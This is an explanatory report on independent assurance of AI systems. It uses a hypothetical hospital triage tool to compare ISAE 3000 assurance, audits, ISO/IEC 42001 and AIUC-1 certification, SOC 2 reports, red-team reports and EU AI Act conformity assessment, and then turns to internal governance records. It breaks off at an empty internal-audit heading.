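# Independent Assurance of AI Systems

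## What assurance of an AI system involves

Assurance of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is work that gives people justified confidence in a stated claim about the system. The claim may be that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, or that a company follows its own safety policy. An assurer, who may be a person or an organization, checks evidence about the claim against set criteria and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. The practice began in accountancy, where outside firms check companies' published financial statements, and later spread to fields such as product safety and cyber security.

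People often have to decide whether to trust an AI system without the information or expertise to examine it, so they turn to assurance. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body that advised on data and AI, starts from this problem. It distinguishes trust, which is whether someone relies on a system, from trustworthiness, which is whether the system deserves that reliance. People who trust a bad system risk harm, and people who distrust a sound one miss out on its benefits. To avoid both, someone has to find out whether the system is trustworthy and explain the answer to the people deciding, at a level of detail they can use.

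### Five elements taken from accountancy

The accountants' definition is in International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000, or ISAE 3000. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote it for checks on anything other than historical financial information, such as sustainability reports and statements of legal compliance. Under the text in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the assurer seeks enough good evidence to state a conclusion, and the conclusion has to raise the confidence of people other than the organisation responsible for the matter. In the framework behind the standard, the IAASB lists five elements:

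- three parties: a responsible party that answers for the matter, an assurer, and the intended users for whom the assurer writes
- subject matter, meaning the thing under examination
- criteria, the benchmarks for judging it
- evidence, sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality
- a conclusion, in a written report

In December 2021 the CDEI applied this list to AI almost unchanged, because it judged that accountancy had set out the requirements most clearly and that other industries already worked in much the same way. It also advised assurers to fit the method to the subject matter. If a property can be stated exactly, formal verification (a mathematical proof that the system has the property) may be enough. If the property is uncertain or open to dispute, such as a system's effect on society, the assurer needs an impact assessment, which relies on structured expert judgement. Performance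 tests and bias checks fall between these two methods.

### A hospital buys a triage tool

A hypothetical hospital is about to buy an AI tool to sort arriving emergency patients by urgency, a job its nurses do now. The vendor claims the tool misses urgent cases no more often than nurses do, and the board wants to know whether that is true.

The vendor is the responsible party, the hospital's board is the intended user, and the assurer might be a testing firm with no stake in the sale. Without the assurer, the board has only the vendor's sales claim. If there is no intended user, the exercise is just the vendor's private quality check, so the IAASB allows the responsible party to be one of the intended users but never the only one. The responsible party is the most likely of the three to be missing. CDEI's *User needs for AI assurance* (2021) describes developers who say they only supply a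 tool for buyers to use properly, and buyers who say it is the developer's job to make the tool work. If the vendor and the hospital each hold the other responsible in this way, nobody answers for the claim, which is why an assurer working under ISAE 3000 looks for a written acknowledgement of responsibility before starting.

"AI triage" is too vague to serve as subject matter. The assurer needs to know which version of the tool the hospital is buying, with which settings, and whether a nurse can overrule it. The tool's miss rate may be quite different when a nurse supervises it than when it works alone. If the parties don't specify these details, the vendor can sell the hospital a different arrangement from the one it tested.

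Choosing the criteria takes the most thought. Suppose the assurer has the records of 2,000 past patients, of whom 200 were urgent. A tool that labelled every patient non-urgent would be 90% accurate but miss all 200, so overall accuracy is not a relevant criterion. Counting only misses is not enough, because a tool that labelled everybody urgent would miss no one but overwhelm the department. The parties also have to define "urgent" without using the nurses' own labels, since the nurses could hardly be wrong when judged against those labels. They might agree to count patients as urgent if they went to intensive care or emergency surgery within 24 hours of arrival. Under ISAE 3000, good criteria are relevant, complete, reliable (different assurers would get consistent results), neutral and understandable, so vague expectations such as "performs safely" do not qualify.

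Now suppose that, on this definition, the nurses missed 16 of the 200 urgent patients and the tool missed 12. The difference of four patients could easily be due to luck in the choice of records, so it does not show that the tool is better. The assurer would need more urgent cases to rule out that the tool is somewhat worse. More records will not help if they are unsuitable, for instance because they come from a children's hospital or because the vendor picked them. The IAASB warns that quantity may not make up for poor quality, and it generally rates evidence that the assurer obtains directly above second-hand evidence.

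The assurer's last step is to state a conclusion. Test results alone are useful, but the board must still decide what they mean. Accountants call an engagement that reports only factual findings an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, and they do not count it as assurance.

### How much assurance, and from whom

An assurer can provide reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the assurer reduces the risk of endorsing a false claim to an acceptably low level, then gives a direct opinion on the claim. For limited assurance, the assurer does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the claim is materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to affect the users' decisions.

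Limited and reasonable assurance involve different procedures. In the hospital's case, an assurer giving limited assurance might read the vendor's study, question the people who ran it and look more closely at the most likely weak points. An assurer giving reasonable assurance would also examine the vendor's internal controls, use more than interviews to confirm that they exist, and probably rerun the tool on records the assurer chose. Under ISAE 3000, several things stay the same at both levels. The test for whether criteria are suitable doesn't change. An assurer giving limited assurance who notices a sign of serious error must keep investigating until the matter is resolved. An assurer also can't switch from reasonable to limited assurance partway through because of a lack of evidence.

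"Limited" assurance can mean anything from just above trivial comfort to just below reasonable assurance, so readers learn little from the label alone. The IAASB bases the choice between limited and reasonable assurance on how seriously a mistaken conclusion could affect users, and by that test a triage tool calls for reasonable assurance. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because the assurer tests only a sample and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The assurer also directly influences only the risk that its own procedures miss an error, not how prone the claim is to error or whether the vendor's controls catch it.

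The other choice is who does the checking. First-party assurance is the vendor testing its own tool. Second-party assurance comes from someone with an interest in the system, such as a hospital running a trial before it buys. Third-party assurance comes from someone independent. The CDEI judged that the first two will often be too weak to justify trust, because the business interests of those who build and sell AI give reason to doubt the findings. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, took the same view of the most advanced systems in an October statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). He argued that the country cannot depend solely on developers to assess the risks of their own technology, and pointed to the government's AI Security Institute, where more than 100 specialists run independent tests.

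Accountants use the word "assurance" more strictly than the AI field does. ISAE 3000 requires an independent assurer, so a vendor's self-test does not qualify, however careful it is. A buyer who hears that a system "has assurance" should therefore ask who gave it. The three parties need not come from three organisations. *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), explains that a company's managers can be the responsible party and its board the intended user, with an outside practitioner checking the managers' work for the board.

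First-party work is still necessary. Under ISAE 3000, whoever makes a claim needs a reasonable basis for it before the outside assessment, and the assessor's report is no substitute for that basis. Outside assessors can also be wrong. The CDEI itself gives the example of the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

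### What each audience cannot find out alone

Three audiences have a stake in the triage tool, and each lacks something different. The organisation that bought it lacks information about how it was built and tested. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the British technology trade association techUK, notes that most organisations buy AI rather than build it. A buyer can watch a demonstration and read the brochure, but it does not see the training data or the tests that went badly, and the vendor may refuse to show them to protect trade secrets. CDEI's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) compares the buyer to a supermarket selling a ready meal. The supermarket does not inspect the farms but relies on standards and checks at each earlier stage of supply. In 2021, many of the equivalent standards and checks for AI did not yet exist.

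Individuals affected by an AI system's decisions have even less information with which to judge it. A patient sees one triage decision and cannot rerun the tool with a different age or surname. Researchers can look for bias by submitting two equally good CVs, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name, and comparing the results, but a job applicant sees only the result for their own CV. According to the CDEI, individuals need to understand enough about the use of AI in decisions affecting them to exercise their rights.

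The wider community cannot see an AI system's total effect unless somebody pools the records of the organisations that use it. If a triage tool missed four more urgent patients in every 200 than nurses would, a single hospital might put it down to chance, but the same shortfall across 100 such hospitals would come to 400 people. Some effects were discovered only because an outsider looked for them. The CDEI credits the MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini with a critical part in uncovering racial and gender bias in AI services from Microsoft, IBM and Amazon.

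One report will not automatically serve all three audiences. When a great many people might read a report, the IAASB lets the assurer limit the intended users to major stakeholders with significant common interests. The assurer then judges which errors matter by that group's shared needs, and does not ordinarily consider the effect on particular users whose needs differ. A report for the hospital's board could therefore be correct about the average patient without covering patients who speak little English. To protect those patients, the parties have to include them among the intended users from the start.

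### Why AI is harder to assure than accounts

Mark Cankett, a Deloitte partner who works on AI assurance, observes in ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025) that people in finance have spent over 200 years building a consistent approach to assurance and are far clearer than those in AI assurance about what their users need.

Age explains only part of the difference between auditing accounts and assuring an AI system. Accounts contain estimates, but they mostly describe transactions that have already happened. A claim about an AI system usually concerns how often it will do something across cases nobody has seen yet, and a finite test can only bound that rate. Suppose the triage tool caught all 200 urgent cases. A tool that misses 1.5% of urgent patients, or three in every 200, would do that about one time in twenty, so a perfect score doesn't rule out that miss rate.

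The bound holds only for patients and working conditions like those in the test. The same system may run on different data, in a different workflow and with more or less human oversight, as Crick (2026) notes in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, which introduces a call for evidence from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute told ICAEW's conference that nobody can evaluate a system without absolute clarity about its use. Szpruch called the results in OpenAI's system cards, the documents that accompany its models, a useful first step but very generic.

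An AI system and the conditions it operates in can change after an assessment. In a hospital, for example, the vendor may update the model, nurses may come to rely on it, and a flu season may change the mix of patients. Accountants have long faced a similar problem when they report on a company's processes. Their conclusion ordinarily covers only the period examined, not whether the process will keep working. That limit may be tolerable for payroll controls, but it is less so for software that can behave differently after an overnight update. The CDEI cautions that complex systems such as AI tend to drift towards unsafe conditions unless someone monitors and maintains them.

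The hardest problem is deciding what criteria to check an AI system against. An accountant checks a company's statements against established reporting rules. In 2021 the CDEI found that people were carrying out AI "audits" without commonly accepted standards, which made the work closer to advice. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) likewise states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". The CDEI thought a universal standard of fairness very unlikely, since distributing advertisements fairly is different from distributing medical care fairly. Standards bodies have since published standards for AI, including one for how an organisation manages it, but a management standard does not specify how many missed patients are acceptable.

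The accountants have no assurance standard specific to AI either. They now have one for sustainability reporting, ISSA 5000 (FM magazine, *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard*), but IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) lists none in preparation for AI, only some information-gathering on assurance of other specific subjects. An assurer who wants to follow the accountants' rules must therefore use the general standard, ISAE 3000, and establish suitable criteria for each job. Two competent assurers could reach opposite conclusions about the same tool from the same 2,000 records if one counted as urgent the patients who went to intensive care and the other counted those whom a senior doctor later judged to have needed treatment within ten minutes.

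## How assurance differs from audit and certification

Suppose the hospital is in the European Union and the vendor of the triage tool answers the board's question with four documents: a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI; a SOC 2 report, in which accountants give an opinion on a company's controls over its information systems; a red-team report by people who tried to make the tool fail; and a declaration that the tool conforms to the EU's AI Act. Even if all four are honest and competent, the board may still not know whether the tool misses more urgent patients than the nurses do. Each document comes from a different kind of check, and the name of a check is a poor guide to what it involves, because different professions use the names differently.

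### Six kinds of check

An evaluation measures how a system performs or behaves on chosen tasks. For example, running the triage tool on old patient records shows how many patients it misses, but not whether that number is acceptable.

An impact assessment is a structured attempt to work out how a system will affect people, for better or worse. *AI assurance?* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, describes assessors working through prompts, workshops and discussions with developers and other people, usually before the system is in use. A risk assessment is similar but focuses on how likely harm is. The organisation running the project often does the work itself, as CDEI notes, sometimes because regulation requires it to.

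An audit is a systematic, documented examination of evidence to decide how far something meets set criteria. Conformity assessment is wider and covers any procedure for showing that something fulfils specified requirements, which can include tests, inspections and audits. A manufacturer checking its own product against a legal requirement is doing conformity assessment.

Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process, person or management system meets a specified standard. Accreditation is formal recognition that a body is competent and impartial enough to test, inspect or certify. CDEI gives the example of the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which accredits laboratories that test for asbestos but does not do the testing itself.

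| Check | Question | Who may do it | What it produces | How long the result holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | How does the system perform on these tasks? | Anyone with enough access | Measurements | For the version and conditions in the test |
| Impact assessment | Whom could the system help or harm, and how? | Usually the organisation that builds or runs it, with or without outsiders | A record of likely effects and planned responses | Until the system or its use changes materially |
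| Audit | How far does the subject matter meet the criteria? | An internal auditor, a buyer or an outsider | Findings, often with a conclusion | For the date or period under examination |
| Conformity assessment | Does it fulfil the specified requirements? | The responsible party or an outside body, as the rules allow | A test report, declaration or certificate | As the law or scheme provides |
| Certification | Does an independent body confirm that it meets the standard? | A third party only | A certificate | Until expiry or withdrawal; normally three years for a management system |
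| Accreditation | Is this body fit to test, inspect or certify? | An accreditation body such as UKAS | Recognition for named activities | Up to five years, with checks in between |

### Three professions, three vocabularies

For accountants, an audit is one kind of assurance engagement, one that gives reasonable assurance on historical financial statements. An accountant who examined the triage tool under ISAE 3000 would be giving assurance but would not normally call the work an audit. American accountants would call it an examination.

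Engineers and product-safety specialists use ISO/IEC 17000, the vocabulary for conformity assessment from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 17000 sorts its terms by stage of work. The stages are selecting what to examine, determining the facts, and then reviewing them and issuing a statement. Where the statement has to stay valid, parts of the work are repeated later, which is called surveillance. An audit is one way of determining the facts, alongside testing and inspection. Certification is a final statement issued by a third party, whereas a vendor's statement about its own product is called a "declaration". Under these definitions, an audit can end without a certificate, either because the findings were bad or because nobody wanted one.

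In British policy, "assurance" is the general heading, and CDEI lists audit, certification, accreditation and impact assessment as tools under it.

Many writers on AI use "assurance", "audit" and "certification" inconsistently. The accountancy body ACCA and the accountancy firm EY surveyed policy texts for their joint paper *AI assessments* and found that these terms and "conformity assessment" were sometimes used interchangeably. Some people in the AI field use "audit" for any scrutiny by a third party, including investigative journalism. ACCA and EY avoided the problem by calling everything an "AI assessment" and sorting assessments by purpose. Governance assessments look at the policies and people around a system, conformity assessments at whether it complies with a law or standard, and performance assessments at how well it does its job.

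New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to get an independent "bias audit", in which the auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The city set no pass mark, so an applicant who hears that a tool "passed its bias audit" has been misled. It is also hard to say what the tool is supposed to conform to under ISO/IEC 17000. Despite its name, the audit is closest to an evaluation by an independent party, and an accountant would probably class it as agreed-upon procedures.

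The rest of this report uses "assurance" as the general term, as British policy does, and uses "audit" and "certification" within it in their ISO senses. This separates the examination (audit) from the statement (certification), which matters to buyers because two certificates can look identical even if one auditor spent two days on the work and the other spent twenty. As in accounting, assurance must end in a conclusion against criteria, so an evaluation or an impact assessment counts as evidence for assurance until somebody draws such a conclusion from it. Unlike in accounting, the term as used here does not guarantee independence.

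### Compliance assurance and risk assurance

CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) distinguishes compliance assurance from risk assurance, a distinction that matters more for choosing a check than the check's name. Compliance assurance compares a system, organisation or person with an existing standard. CDEI includes formal verification, compliance audits, certification and accreditation here. Risk assurance is an open-ended inquiry into how a system works and what harm it might do. In this group CDEI places impact assessments, red teaming, bias audits that submit paired CVs, and impact evaluations, which examine a system's effects after its introduction.

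Compliance assurance and risk assurance require different skills and leave the hard judgements to different people. In compliance assurance, the standards body has already decided what matters, and the assurer applies its decision. This makes results comparable across vendors, but the assurer can do little to account for the particular circumstances of one hospital. In risk assurance, the people doing the work decide which risks to consider and how much evidence is enough. CDEI observes that risk assurance is easier for large organisations with their own compliance staff.

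Who takes part in a risk assessment also affects which risks come up. In the Canadian government's algorithmic impact assessment, as the Ada Lovelace Institute described it in 2023, a public body's project team answers 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation. A version for Britain's National Health Service brings in a panel of patients, doctors and nurses. A patient who speaks little English might tell such a panel that a triage tool depends on how people describe their pain, which a project team could easily overlook.

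CDEI treats independence as essential for compliance assurance but optional for risk assurance. This makes sense when an executive wants to know what could go wrong, because a colleague who knows the system may find more than an outside assessor would. It is harder to defend when people outside the organisation rely on the result. They can compare a compliance report with the published standard, but they cannot look up which risks a risk assessor should have considered, so they depend more on the assessor's candour. If a vendor assesses the risks of its own tool and publishes the outcome, readers have to trust its choice of which risks to examine as well as its findings.

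CDEI saw people misuse both impact assessments and compliance audits. Some demanded impact assessments to establish basic compliance, which led to long, burdensome exercises for problems that many organisations share and a common standard could settle. Others expected a compliance audit to answer broad questions about a system's effects. In CDEI's view, compliance methods should cover common quality and safety issues, and impact assessments should cover issues specific to a particular setting, where the organisation's own knowledge is most useful.

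To choose, the hospital's board can try to write down in advance what would count as failure. If it can name a specific failure, such as "the tool misses more urgent patients than nurses do", it should ask for an evaluation with an independent assurer's conclusion on it. If the concern is that the tool will make the department worse in some way nobody has foreseen, an impact assessment involving nurses and patients is the better start. If that assessment uncovers a specific danger, such as nurses ceasing to question the tool, the board can turn it into a criterion and have someone check it. CDEI describes a similar sequence for developers, who should red-team and assess their own systems and then have an outside body test that work.

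### An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 specifies what an organisation needs in order to manage AI responsibly: a policy, people with defined duties, procedures for assessing risks and impacts, and regular review. The certificate covers this management system. An auditor checks whether the vendor has a procedure for testing the triage tool, whether staff follow it and whether managers act on bad results. Because the vendor sets its own performance targets, it could choose an undemanding one, meet it, document everything and still qualify for the certificate.

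The certificate is still useful to the board, because a vendor with a working management system is more likely to notice when the tool deteriorates and should have test records that an assurer can examine. But the board should read the scope statement, since the certificate may cover only one of the vendor's divisions or product lines.

One such certificate may involve several organisations. UKAS assesses certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. In July 2025 ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. The certifier audits the vendor's management system, and the vendor's managers oversee the tool. All of them can do their jobs properly without an outsider running the tool on a patient record.

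An accountant could also check the vendor against ISO/IEC 42001. ACCA and EY describe how an assurer might do this under ISAE 3000, using the ISO standard as the criteria. The vendor would then receive an assurance report with a conclusion rather than a certificate. Because more than one kind of check can use the same standard, "assessed against ISO/IEC 42001" is incomplete unless the vendor also says who assessed it and what they issued.

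### A SOC 2 report with an AI agent certificate

A SOC 2 examination produces a report in which a licensed accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls. It does not produce a certificate, although people often call companies "SOC 2 certified". The examination covers security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

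Of these subjects, processing integrity sounds closest to the board's question. It covers whether the system processes data completely and accurately enough to meet the vendor's own objectives. If the vendor never set an objective for the share of urgent patients the tool should catch, an accountant can give a clean opinion on a tool that reliably produces poor rankings.

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which publishes the SOC 2 criteria, has proposed revising them to cover AI. According to Umesh, the October 2026 draft adds points of focus on model monitoring, data poisoning (corrupting the data from which a model learns), prompt manipulation and the risks of automated decisions. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the final criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027. Points of focus help accountants judge a criterion but do not add separate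 requirements. The accountant would still be assessing controls, such as whether the vendor has a sound way to monitor its model.

In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that combines a SOC 2 examination with a test of the AI itself. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The two organisations call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It is still a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's own magazine.

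The pairing combines an accountant's opinion on a company's controls with a certificate for a particular agent. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, contrasts AIUC-1 with ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management system around an agent rather than the agent itself. When Schellman, an American assessment firm, does AIUC-1 work, it gathers the audit evidence, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. According to Sensiba, another firm that sells the service, the auditors look at code, configuration and logs. CFO Dive reports that when the accountancy firm KPMG had one of its own tools certified, the tool went through more than 900 technical tests, including attempts to slip it hidden instructions. According to the same article, KPMG reported no critical or major vulnerabilities.

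AIUC-1 certification comes much closer to assessing how a system behaves than a SOC 2 report alone. But Zeltser points out that a company can satisfy some of the AIUC-1 controls with documents alone, so a certificate does not mean that anyone tested every control. AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents, which could make it stricter, since it would pay for failures it overlooked, or more lenient, since certificates bring in customers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the pairing promising but argues that better methods cannot make results credible unless the assessors are expert, independent and accountable. The point is sound, though Desai's firm would gain from such a rule.

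If the triage tool were an agent that could order blood tests or page a doctor, the board would have good reason to want both parts. The board would still need a separate study of missed patients, because a tool that resists attack may still triage poorly.

### A red-team report with no criteria

Suppose the testers in the vendor's red-team report spent two weeks trying to make the tool rank a seriously ill patient as non-urgent. They found 17 ways to do it, and the vendor fixed 15. Readers can't tell from the report whether that is good enough, because nobody decided beforehand what result would be acceptable.

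CDEI counts red teaming as risk assurance, even without criteria. An accountant would not count it as assurance because two of the five elements, the criteria and the conclusion, are missing. Both positions are reasonable for their purposes. The vendor's engineers can start repairing the 17 faults they learned of without a formal conclusion, but a list of faults gives the board little help in deciding whether to buy.

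One successful attack by a red team proves that a weakness exists, but a failure to find any might mean that the tool is robust, or that the testers were inexperienced, short of time or without access to the settings that matter. Severity labels help only if the testers defined them before testing. A finding of "no major vulnerabilities" is informative when "major" has a published definition, but means very little if the testers chose the definition afterwards.

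The parties can turn the exercise into assurance by agreeing on the claim and the conditions before it begins. They might specify that five testers with clinical training, each with 40 hours and full access to the settings, will try to make the tool rank a patient with textbook signs of stroke as non-urgent, and that the tool fails if any of them succeeds. An assurer can then examine how the exercise went and conclude whether the tool met the criterion, which gives the board a narrow but usable conclusion. The open-ended exercise is still worth doing, because testers who pursue only the agreed target will miss problems that nobody thought to include.

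### An EU AI Act conformity assessment

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, must complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider does this itself, with no outside party involved, through a procedure called internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to check whether the AI system meets them too, and verifies that the design process and the plan for later monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules.

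Biometric systems, such as those for remote identification, are the main exception on the list. Their providers may use internal control only if they have followed harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the European Commission, for the Act's technical requirements. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national authority. AI in a regulated product follows the procedure for that product. Emergency patient triage is on the Act's high-risk list, but a triage tool may also be a medical device, and under the EU's medical-device rules most software that informs diagnosis or treatment must go to a notified body. The board can tell which route the vendor took from the CE marking, which is followed by a notified body's identification number if one was responsible for the assessment.

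Internal control meets ISO's full definition of conformity assessment and is a form of first-party assurance, but it is not certification. EU lawmakers defended it on the grounds that few outside certifiers had experience with AI, and so limited compulsory third-party assessment, at least in the Act's early years. That is a fair argument about capacity, but it doesn't address the CDEI's worry that developers have a commercial interest in the result. The provider does face penalties for a false declaration, so the declaration carries more weight than a marketing claim.

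The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the date for uses on the Act's list moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, according to a timeline by the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), an American policy group. A vendor that offers a declaration of conformity in December 2026 is therefore early, and the board might ask which requirements the vendor used.

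A provider might ask for independent assurance because the harmonised standards are late. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, lawmakers blame delays in the standards and in national conformity assessment arrangements for making compliance more burdensome than expected. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Until the Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, it is only voluntary guidance. After that, a provider that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity. The law firm CMS explains that authorities can still challenge such a provider, but the burden of proof shifts in the provider's favour.

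One standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, has reached that stage. It was the first that the European standards bodies published in support of the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, but standards for the system's properties and the control of its risks are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft out for comment in May. A provider can thus gain a presumption that its quality management is adequate but still have to show, by its own reasoning, that the tool is accurate enough. Whoever writes the remaining standards will in effect decide what "enough" means, so it matters who they are. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints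 about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how open and inclusive the process is.

### Whether certification freezes a moving target

Critics of certification object that a certificate records a judgement made at one time, while the system keeps changing. ACCA and EY warn that drift in a model's results can make an assessment outdated and misleading. A misleading certificate may be worse than none if it leads the nurses to check the tool less carefully.

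Defenders reply that certifiers plan for this. A certificate for a management system normally lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the standard. Under the AI Act, a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for the uses on the Act's list and five for AI in regulated products, and a substantial modification at any time requires a new conformity assessment. That rule also applies when providers assess their own systems through internal control. The provider may exempt changes that it planned and documented at the first assessment, so a tool that keeps learning does not need a new assessment after every change.

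The strength of this reply depends on what the certificate covers. It is quite strong for ISO/IEC 42001, because a company's procedures change slowly, a yearly visit will catch most lapses, and the auditor examines how the company handles change. It is much weaker for a model's behaviour. If the vendor updates its tool every month, it will release twelve versions between annual audits, and an expiry date three years away offers no protection against a bad one. The substantial-modification rule addresses this problem more directly, but under internal control the provider initially decides whether a change is substantial.

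More frequent testing covers more versions of a system. AIUC has its certified agents tested every quarter, so an agent updated monthly would have four of every twelve versions tested. But Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer who wants the quarterly results has to ask for them. AIUC also revises its standard every quarter, according to Sensiba. This helps the standard keep up with new kinds of attack but makes certificates harder to compare, since two agents certified six months apart may have met different requirements.

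Certifying a fixed version is also useful. A certificate that names version 3.2 of the triage tool, its settings and the date remains true of that version, and it gives the hospital something definite to compare with version 3.3. But if the certificate names only the product, the vendor can keep displaying it through any number of updates. Before relying on a certificate, the board should find out which version the assessor examined and what changes would require the vendor to call the assessor back.

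## Setting up governance and internal reporting that produce evidence

An assurer can find out which version of the triage tool a certificate covers only if the vendor recorded it at the time. Records of failed tests, complaints from nurses and the reasons for releasing an update will also be lost unless somebody has the job of keeping them. An organisation that wants outsiders to vouch for its AI therefore has to set up structures that produce records as people work, well before it hires an assurer. The order in which it sets up these structures matters, because nobody can own, assess or audit a system that the organisation doesn't know it has.

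### An inventory, and an owner for each system

The inventory lists every AI system the organisation builds, buys or runs. A useful entry gives the system's purpose, version and supplier, the people it affects and the date of its last assessment. An assurer can then sample from the full list. If a hospital instead picks five systems for the assurer to check, the findings apply only to those five.

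Most inventories fail by leaving out AI systems. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 20 agencies' inventories in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but 15 had gaps or errors in their entries, even though the government required them to keep an inventory. Suppliers and staff can also introduce AI without a purchase order, when a supplier adds it to existing software in an update or staff start using a chatbot on their own accounts. An assurer can look for gaps by picking software from invoices or from screens on a hospital ward and checking whether it appears in the inventory.

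Each entry then needs an owner, a named person with the authority to change the system or switch it off. Ownership creates a record of approvals, accepted risks and refusals, and it gives the assurer someone to sign the acknowledgement of responsibility that ISAE 3000 requires. It fails when the owner is a committee, has left, or lacks the authority to act. For example, the hospital's head of IT may be listed as the triage tool's owner when only the clinical director could tell the nurses to stop using it. A quick test is to ask when the owner last delayed or refused something. An owner who never has may have seen only good proposals, but may also have approved proposals without reviewing them.

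### Risk assessments and controls that someone can check

The owner's first job is the risk assessment. The record should show which harms the team considered, how likely and how serious it judged each one, what it decided to do and who disagreed. Suppose the hospital's team rates the risk that the tool misses an urgent patient as high, lists the nurses' power to overrule the tool as a safeguard, and records the remaining risk as low. The lower rating depends entirely on nurses spotting the tool's mistakes, so it is a guess unless someone has measured how often they do.

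A team may also write its assessment to suit a decision it has already taken. If a high score brings delay or extra scrutiny, the team has a reason to score low. To check for this, an assurer can compare the date of the assessment with the date of the contract and ask for an example of an assessment that changed a plan.

A control is a step meant to prevent or catch a particular failure. For example, a triage nurse confirms or changes every ranking, and the software logs the choice and the time, which provides evidence that the step happened. "Nurses oversee the tool" is too vague to count as a control, because nobody could tell whether it happened.

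Somebody still has to interpret that evidence. If the log covers 10,000 patients and the nurses changed ten rankings, the tool could be very good, or the nurses could be missing most of its errors. Suppose a tenth of the patients were urgent and the tool missed 6% of them, as in the earlier test. It then missed about 60, and the nurses corrected at most ten of those, even though the control operated exactly as written. Other controls fail because staff do the work without recording it, then fill in the forms the week before an audit. Automatic logs are harder to backfill than a spreadsheet.

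### The three lines model

People who run a system are badly placed to judge their own controls, so larger organisations separate running a system from overseeing it and checking it. The most widely known scheme for this comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, which set out the current version in *The IIA's Three Lines Model* (2020):

- The first line is the people who provide the product or service and manage its risks from day to day.
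- The second line is specialists who support, monitor and challenge them on risk.
- The third line is internal audit, which gives the board independent assurance and advice about how well the organisation governs itself and manages its risks.

In the hospital, the emergency department and the tool's owner are the first line. The clinical safety team and the data protection officer might be the second. A vendor with 15 employees cannot staff three separate lines. The IIA accepts that first- and second-line roles may overlap, but says internal audit should stay separate from management's decisions.

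The second line, or risk function, produces its most useful evidence when it disagrees with someone. An assurer will want to see its written objections, the conditions it attached to approvals, the exceptions it granted and records of what happened afterwards. In their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), American bank regulators asked for "effective challenge" of banks' statistical models, which they said depends on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. A risk team whose bonuses depend on the launch date has the wrong incentives, and one that managers can overrule without giving a reason has little influence. A risk team also loses independence if it designs the vendor's safety tests, because it will later have to review its own work.

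The model has a mixed record in banking, which adopted it early. After the financial crisis, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that the older "three lines of defence" had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Banks had blurred responsibilities, and their risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people bringing in the money. The IIA has since revised the model and dropped the word "defence", but an organisation can adopt the new version without giving these staff more status. The outcome of the second line's most recent objection to a profitable plan is therefore better evidence than an organisation chart.

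### Internal audit

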